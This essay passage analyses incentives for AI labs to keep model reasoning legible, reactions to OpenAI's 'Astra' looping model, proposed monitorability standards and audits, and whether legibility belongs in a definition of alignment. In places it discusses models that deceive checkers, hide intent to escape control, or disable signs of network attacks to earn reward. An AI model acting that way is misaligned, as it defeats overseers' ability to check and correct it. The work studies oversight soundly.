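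The companies might stay legible without government enforcement if they compete year after year and can see what the other sells. If each stays legible until the other goes opaque, and then goes opaque for good, the company that goes opaque first gains 4 this year and loses 4 in every later year. Staying legible is therefore worthwhile if a company values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. A company that expects a decisive lead within a year has no reason to value later years so highly, so a voluntary arrangement is weakest in Kokotajlo's first scenario.

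### Work that a laboratory doesn't sell

The example assumes that any loss of performance hurts a product in the market. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a product, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. But he largely exempted alignment research from this concern, and he thinks companies should share the results of that research freely.

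Leike's calculation that a 1,000% tax could be affordable assumed a new round of alignment research for each generation of AI. If researchers instead need to find one lasting solution, the total cost only has to be less than humanity can raise in time. For example, if the research would cost $50 million without any tax and people could raise $5 billion, a tenfold increase would leave plenty of money and a hundredfold increase would be just affordable. He concludes that a cost 10 or 100 times higher could be acceptable.

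Delay is still a problem in both cases. Leike writes that if alignment research falls behind, developers would have to slow or pause AI progress, which is very hard to coordinate. The exemption also covers only part of a laboratory's internal work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward AI systems that improve AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A laboratory that insisted on checking every idea from such a system would fall behind one that didn't, even if neither sold the system's work.

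### Buyers who pay for work they can check

Some writers on AI safety think the argument overlooks alignment windfalls, which are investments that make AI safer and also earn the company money within months. Regulation, public awareness and competition for talented employees can create these windfalls. Legibility might be one when customers stake their reputations on AI-assisted work, as scientists do when they use AI to review the literature. An AI research assistant that splits its work into steps the scientist can follow would then be both safer and a better product.

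In the two-developer example, extra profit from selling legible code has the same effect as a charge on opaque code, so it too has to exceed 4. The best evidence that customers reward alignment comes from OpenAI's early models. Leike reports that human evaluators on average preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, even though that version of InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many weights. Alignment made the product better, so the tax was negative. But InstructGPT was easier to use, which customers notice at once, whereas being able to check an answer matters only when the answer is wrong.

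Leike's other example goes the opposite way. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safety restrictions, and two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. He warns that the products also differed in other ways.

Software buyers also prefer speed. The company in the study by He and colleagues tripled its code changes and let programs do most of the reviewing. According to Kahn, many business customers now complain about the price of advanced models. That makes cheaper, less readable designs more attractive. A buyer who can't check an output also has trouble noticing that a more careful supplier makes fewer mistakes, so she has little reason to pay that supplier more.

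Buyers who are legally responsible for errors have a stronger motive to demand outputs they can check. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Such fines give lawyers a reason to want citations they can look up, but the fines affect the developer only if enough users change suppliers.

### Reactions to Astra

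Outsiders could see this pressure in the case of OpenAI's Astra model. After The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on the looping technique, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Most of the fear was about what companies would do next. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary that collects reactions to the release, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warns that OpenAI could now greatly increase the looping. Nathan Calvin expected other companies to find the technique soon and perhaps to put efficiency ahead of monitoring. Alex Mallen added that returning to models that reason in ordinary language would later be very costly. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* repeats The Information's claim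 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique, but this is weak evidence that anyone is copying it.

Unreadable reasoning may have a commercial benefit besides lower cost. Kahn notes that it makes a model harder to distill, that is, to use its outputs to train a smaller model. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models this way.

OpenAI staff replied that the alarm itself could do damage. Jakub Pachocki wrote that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He also wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His colleague Micah Carroll said a race started by a false belief about OpenAI would be "incredibly stupid".

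In the two-developer example a false belief makes no difference, because going opaque is more profitable whatever the other company does. Beliefs matter if going opaque alone earns less, say 9 instead of 14, because the opaque system is harder to control and drives away some customers. Each company then earns more by staying legible if the other does (10 against 9) and by going opaque if the other does (6 against 4). Both companies could stay legible or both could stay opaque, but a rumor that the other has switched is enough to move both from legible to opaque, where each earns 6 instead of 10. OpenAI's staff seem to have something like this in mind.

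Carroll gives a reason to think the payoffs do look like this. He expects monitoring to become a bottleneck soon for responsible developers, because a slightly misaligned model can do more harm as its abilities grow. The commentary extends this to irresponsible developers, on the grounds that nobody wants to use an unreliable system, not even the company that built it. This is plausible for failures that show up quickly and hurt the developer, but subtle errors in a customer's code or a research result may do neither.

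Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that a race to the bottom had already begun, and that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to set up the industry standard himself. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wanted the leading labs to commit to never training a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable frontier model.

Some of OpenAI's staff doubted that a standard should protect written reasoning at all. Joshua Achiam argued that monitoring it was too brittle to be a basis for long-term safety, and that efforts to make models legible should go far beyond it. Another employee, who writes as roon, predicted that within a year monitors that read a model's internal computations would be at least as good. Ryan Greenblatt doubted this. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early. Shavit's point is stronger as long as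 the replacement doesn't exist. But Achiam's objection is a reason to write any standard in terms of what a checker can establish, so that it still applies if the method changes.

### Proposals for a common standard

The large AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, made a proposal before Astra. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended in January that developers agree on standard tests of how readable and faithful a model's reasoning is. The recommendation is not binding. Published scores would help a company see whether its competitors were holding back, but would not make holding back more profitable.

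A rule that only banned looping might achieve little. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two rough indicators of monitorability. One was how much a model can do without written reasoning, which increased with some architecture changes but also with better pretraining. The other was how well a model can control what it writes, which could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. If so, reasoning will become less readable even if no developer chooses to give up readability, and a developer who insists on readable reasoning may eventually have to stop scaling.

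On 22 November Pachocki proposed limits on scaling. Developers would commit not to pass a common threshold until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next token, or piece of text. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when it reaches around 0.68 to 0.70.

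Companies can't compare these scores directly, because their models cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the score per token. If one model cuts a passage into 130 tokens and scores 0.80, and another cuts it into 160 and scores 0.65, both have a total prediction error of 104. They predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Developers could solve this by measuring the error per word on the same text.

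Deciding what happens at the limit is harder. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki also named no first limit or date. He did publish years of OpenAI's scores, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him conceding that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The disclosure was a real sacrifice and is better evidence of sincerity than an undefined limit, but it still leaves OpenAI free to continue if the others do.

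### What existing rules require

Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that making AI systems more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize them. Existing law only partly protects that ability.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

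People can interpret an output without being able to check it. A recruiter may know exactly what a score of 62 out of 100 means, and have the power to overrule it, but be unable to tell whether the applicant deserved it. The Act applies a stricter rule to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes checkability a condition of use, but only for one narrow kind of output. An AI-written sorting routine would usually fall outside both rules.

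General-purpose models such as Astra come under a separate part of the Act, and companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The filing gives the regulator information about legibility, but doesn't by itself require a minimum level of legibility.

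The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even weaker in law, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to supervise themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these promises requires that a person be able to check a system's outputs.

Audits could still provide the detection required in the two-developer example. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, compared the public argument over Astra to a dispute about a company's finances without audited accounts. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and it says these agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to test, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert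 its developers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. If evidence is removed, competitors deciding whether to hold back would have to take some of Apollo's conclusions on trust.

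## Is legibility a criterion about behavior?

If legibility is a property of outputs, an outside assessor can enforce a legibility rule by examining the outputs a company sells. If it depends on why a system produced them, she needs access to the system's internals, which companies guard much more closely. This distinction also determines whether a definition of alignment based only on a system's outputs would still be based only on outputs if it included legibility.

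### Definitions based on behavior and on motive

Researchers often disagree about what has to be aligned. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, show that some mean measurable behavior, which should match what the developers intend. Others, who fear that AI systems could seize control, mean the outcome a system is working toward, which the system may have reason to hide. These two ideals can conflict. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods is progress under the behavioral definition, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that the more competent model could also scheme more effectively.

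Christiano's definition of alignment is about motive. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* he says that an assistant who learns more becomes a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what a motive is in an AI system. It can't just be the training objective, because, as he points out, evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but that doesn't give people an incentive to maximize it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same idea.

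Most research is behavioral in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains that scientists largely don't know what goals today's leading systems have, if any, so current work deals only with whether those systems behave as intended. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) adds that many developers don't release their models' weights, so outside researchers can study only inputs and outputs.

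In 2014, Christiano himself proposed something closer to a criterion about behavior, which he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer never has to specify a goal. Like the checkability requirement, this approach gives up some good actions because the agent does only what looks good to both itself and the overseer.

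### Testing legibility from the output alone

Kirchner and colleagues describe legibility as letting a checker verify a solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Zhang and colleagues call their version "verifiability without transparency". Under this approach, a person decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or its supporting argument, without seeing the model's internal state or reconstructing how it reached the answer.

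Neither paper addresses whether this makes legibility a behavioral property, but their definitions suggest a test. Suppose two AI systems return identical, plainly written sorting routines, one trying to help and the other trying to win trust that it intends to abuse. A reviewer would check both routines the same way and reach the same verdict, so they are equally legible. But Christiano's definition treats the two systems differently.

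On this test, a property is output-based if two systems that produce the same outputs can't differ in it. An output-based definition of alignment already refers to an output and an evaluator. Legibility adds what a checker can follow, which is also a fact outside the system, so the definition stays output-based.

"The same outputs" can mean the outputs two systems have produced so far or everything they would produce on any input. The difference matters because, as *From personas to intentions* notes, two systems with different objectives can behave identically on almost every ordinary input and diverge only in rare cases. Hubinger uses the wider meaning in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. His version of intent alignment depends on a "behavioral objective", roughly the goal that an ideal method would infer from unlimited data about what the system does. Even intent is then a fact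 about behavior, though nobody could observe enough behavior to be sure of it. One reader also objected that it is far from clear what the ideal method would be. An assessor needs something she can examine now, and the legibility of a particular output to a particular checker seems to qualify, but there are three reasons to doubt it.

### One output, two checkers

Suppose an AI system translates a Japanese contract into English. A bilingual lawyer can compare the two texts line by line, but her colleague who reads only English can't tell if a clause is missing. The translation is legible only to the first lawyer, so its legibility depends on the reader as well as the text.

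Whether someone can check an output depends on time as well as skill. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, paraphrases the philosopher Paul Humphreys as calling a process epistemically opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey its steps in time. The second lawyer could judge the translation if she had a month to hire another translator.

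However, legibility depends on the output and the person checking it, not on the system's motives. Output-based definitions already depended on an evaluator before anyone added legibility, though legibility makes this harder to ignore. If the bilingual lawyer resigns, the translation system stops meeting the definition, although nothing in the system has changed.

A company can limit the problem by deciding before the output arrives who will check it, with what tools and in how much time. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that people should state their intentions in advance, because if they decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm "unintended". Großmann doesn't discuss checkers, but the same reasoning applies, since a company that chooses its checker after seeing the output can probably find somebody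 who claims to understand it.

Choosing the checker in advance also helps against a system that tries to change her judgment. Großmann warns that AI systems may shift the preferences and values that people use to judge them. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes a partial defense for approval-directed agents. The overseer judges each plan by his current values, so a plan to brainwash him gets a low score. This works only if he can recognize the manipulation. For example, a series of translations might slowly accustom lawyers to loose wording without ever including a step that anyone would reject.

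A checker who relies on an AI critic depends on a second system that she may not be able to survey either. Schliesser finds the same pattern in Rousseau, who noted that a ruler unable to observe a whole nation has to govern through officials, and these officials can be opaque too. The legibility of an output then depends on the behavior of several systems, but still not on the motives of the system that produced it.

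### What other systems could have written

Suppose an AI system claims that 8,051 isn't prime and gives its factors as 83 and 97. The checker multiplies them and gets 8,051. No system could have misled her with a claim of this kind, because wrong factors would give a product other than 8,051.

Suppose the system claims that no whole number from 2 to 80 divides 8,051 and assures her that it has tried them all. She accepts the claim, which is true. But given the same assurance, she would also have accepted the false claim that no number in that range divides 8,137, which is 79 × 103. She can't discover this fault by studying the true claim.

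Checkability includes soundness, the condition that the checker rejects wrong solutions even from provers that try to deceive her. A system's whole record of outputs can't establish this, so a definition that requires soundness depends on more than what the system has produced.

The criterion still does not concern motives. Soundness is a property of the checking procedure, and a company can try to establish it once, before any output arrives. Each output then only has to pass the check, as with the random checks of the conference schedule. A sneaky prover's role is to deceive, but the soundness condition concerns the texts it could write, whatever its reason for writing them.

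This answer is weaker if the company can only estimate soundness by testing, as it must with a trained verifier or a human reader. If a more skilled deceiver appears next year, passing the same check will be weaker evidence. Handwritten signatures likewise become weaker evidence when forgery gets easier, even though genuine signatures look the same.

An imperfect check also makes the source of an output relevant. Suppose 70% of a system's outputs are correct, and the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. An output she accepts is then correct about 96% of the time. A second system is equally accurate, and she still accepts 95% of its correct outputs, but its developers trained it so hard to please her that she also accepts half of its wrong ones. Outputs she accepts from this system are correct only about 82% of the time. If both systems send her the same text,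 she has reason to trust it less when it comes from the second. Unless she never accepts a wrong output, she can describe an output's legibility without knowing its source, but she can't decide how much confidence to place in it. Even so, what she needs to know about the source is an error rate, which is a fact about its behavior.

### Reasons that did not drive the answer

Suppose a town council asks an AI system which of two builders should repair a bridge. The system writes a short memo recommending one of them, on the grounds that this builder made the lower bid, finished its last five projects on time and has valid insurance. A council officer confirms all three claims. But the system tends to recommend whichever builder comes first in the file.

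The memo is legible, but it doesn't explain how the system reached its recommendation. A system that had actually weighed the bids could have written the same memo word for word, so a rule that accepts the memo from one system and rejects it from the other is about the inner process. An output-based definition of legibility would no longer be based only on outputs if it also required explanations to match the real reasoning.

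The simplest answer is to leave this demand out, as Kirchner and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. For a single bridge, three true and relevant reasons may be enough.

The council still loses something, because if the choice depends on the order of the file, next year's recommendation could be poor even though its memo reads equally well. The officer can detect some hidden influences by examining more behavior. If she resubmits the file with the builders in the opposite order and the recommendation changes, she knows that the memo left something out. But *From personas to intentions* holds that behavior is often consistent with more than one intention, and no number of resubmitted files can rule out every hidden influence. People who read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating face the same limit.

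Some definitions of misalignment deliberately refer to reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts a system's behavior as misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers wouldn't endorse. These are factors in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral without knowing about the funeral, the harm is a mistake, not misalignment. The same joke from a system that knew about the funeral would presumably be misaligned. The definition therefore depends on both the output and its cause.

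*The Specification Trap* (2025) moves further from behavior, arguing that a system that complies with human values may still not be robustly aligned. It could appear to respond to moral reasons and still fall short if it is only optimizing a fixed reward. Anyone who accepts this view can value legible outputs but can't count them as alignment without also knowing something about how the system works.

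### Part of alignment, or evidence about an output

The place of legibility in a definition of alignment depends on what legibility is for. On a constitutive reading, legibility is part of alignment, so an illegible output lacks something that alignment requires. On an evidential reading, legibility helps a checker find out whether an output is good, but the output's quality doesn't depend on her finding out. None of the works discussed here makes this distinction, though Kirchner and colleagues come close to the evidential reading when they present legibility as a way to increase confidence in a model's outputs.

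Christiano has described a case that separates the readings. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. Suppose the design would work. On the constitutive reading, the proposal isn't aligned, because the checker couldn't judge it when it arrived. That remains true even if people build the accelerator and it runs perfectly for 30 years. On the evidential reading, the proposal is good but nobody yet has grounds for saying so, and rejecting it is a real loss. Christiano worries that people who always refuse such proposals permanently give up many things AI could do for them.

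Suppose a system wants to escape human control and behaves well until it gets the chance. It writes a correct sorting routine in clear code. If an output is aligned when it is legible and correct, the routine is aligned, and the system doesn't count as misaligned under an output-based definition. It doesn't count as misaligned under Hubinger's impact alignment either, until it does something harmful. Under Christiano's definition, it was misaligned all along.

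On the evidential reading, the company can install the routine if the check is sound, because the evidence that the routine is good then doesn't depend on the system's intentions. It can also refuse to let the system manage its payments, since a clear routine is almost no evidence of those intentions. Courts similarly accept a genuine document from a witness who hopes to mislead them. More good code wouldn't show that the system's intentions are good either. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the central difficulty is that nobody can safely and directly test whether an advanced system has the right motives, because the most direct test would be to give it a real opportunity to take over and see what it does.

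The evidential reading seems better in both cases. It also explains why other evidence can replace legibility, as when a kernel accepts a proof that nobody can read. But it doesn't complete the output-based definition. The two wordings of that definition still give different answers about the compressed sorting routine, so the reviewer learns what to do with the routine but not whether it is aligned. The constitutive reading does settle that question, but its answer can change just because a lawyer or programmer resigns.

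Legibility is part of what makes some outputs good. A court that imprisons someone owes that person reasons that others can examine, so an unintelligible ruling is a worse ruling even if its verdict is right. Mathematics is a less obvious example. Schliesser discusses remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao, who values the slow process of discovery, including dead ends, because it teaches mathematicians how their methods work and how different fields connect. Schliesser concludes that when an AI system goes straight to an answer, people face a trade-off between truth and informativeness. For a reader who wants to learn from a proof, an unreadable one is less valuable as well as harder to trust. A sorting routine that nobody will modify doesn't need to teach anyone anything, so its legibility matters only as evidence that it works.

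### The charge of changing the subject

A critic could say that the checkability requirement avoids the question it was supposed to answer, which is how to tell whether an opaque output is good. The requirement rejects all opaque outputs, including the good ones. A school whose teachers can't grade essays fairly could similarly set only multiple-choice tests, but the teachers would be no better at judging essays.

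The natural reply is that the rule guides action under ignorance and doesn't measure an output's value. "Unacceptable" means that the company shouldn't use the output on the evidence it has now. A regulator that refuses to license an untested drug isn't claiming that the drug doesn't work. Großmann argues that people shouldn't infer misalignment from bad results, by comparison with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time and not by how it turned out. The comparison also fits the reviewer. She may have decided well if she rejects a routine that she couldn't judge, even if it was flawless, and may only have been lucky if she installs it and nothing goes wrong.

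How well the reply works depends on where the company applies the rule. If the rule is a gate, it determines only which outputs the company uses, so the reply works. If the rule is part of the definition of alignment, the charge is fair, because calling a system misaligned is a claim about the system, not about what its checkers know. Using the rule in a training reward falls between these cases. The developer may give opaque outputs a low score because nobody could judge them, but training treats that score the same as a low score for a wrong answer. The system learns to stop producing opaque outputs, including good ones, so a better checker will later have none to reconsider.

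Not knowing whether an output is correct isn't enough reason to refuse it, either, because the right choice also depends on how much harm a wrong output would do. A patient with no other options may reasonably accept a treatment plan that no doctor can fully justify. So a company that defends the rule as a guide to action must also defend its estimate of the harm.

In a discussion of how to oversee systems that know more than their overseers, Christiano rejected the idea of trying opaque outputs and keeping the ones that work, because an output can appear to work for reasons that the system understands and the overseer doesn't. In his example, a system earns a reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack on a computer network, and it learns to disable whatever would reveal one. Good results can replace legibility only if the system can't influence how people measure them, as in chess.

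Christiano also doubted that people can make sense of a rule to accept only actions they understand, because any action has many consequences and people understand only some of them. This objection is weak when the rule is applied to a narrow claim, such as that a routine sorts every list. It is much stronger when the rule is applied to a city's new bus network, because somebody first has to decide which consequences a checker must understand. Two cities could apply the same rule to the same proposal and reach opposite verdicts because they chose different consequences.

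The defense from ignorance is most convincing if the ignorance is temporary, so that rejected outputs can be reassessed with better tools or more time. Schliesser, however, expects checking to become harder because, as AI systems solve the easier problems, people will understand the surrounding field less well, and judging the remaining answers will take more skill and cost more. If that is right, a company with a fixed budget for checking will reject a growing number of good outputs, and it will have to avoid more harm to justify the loss.
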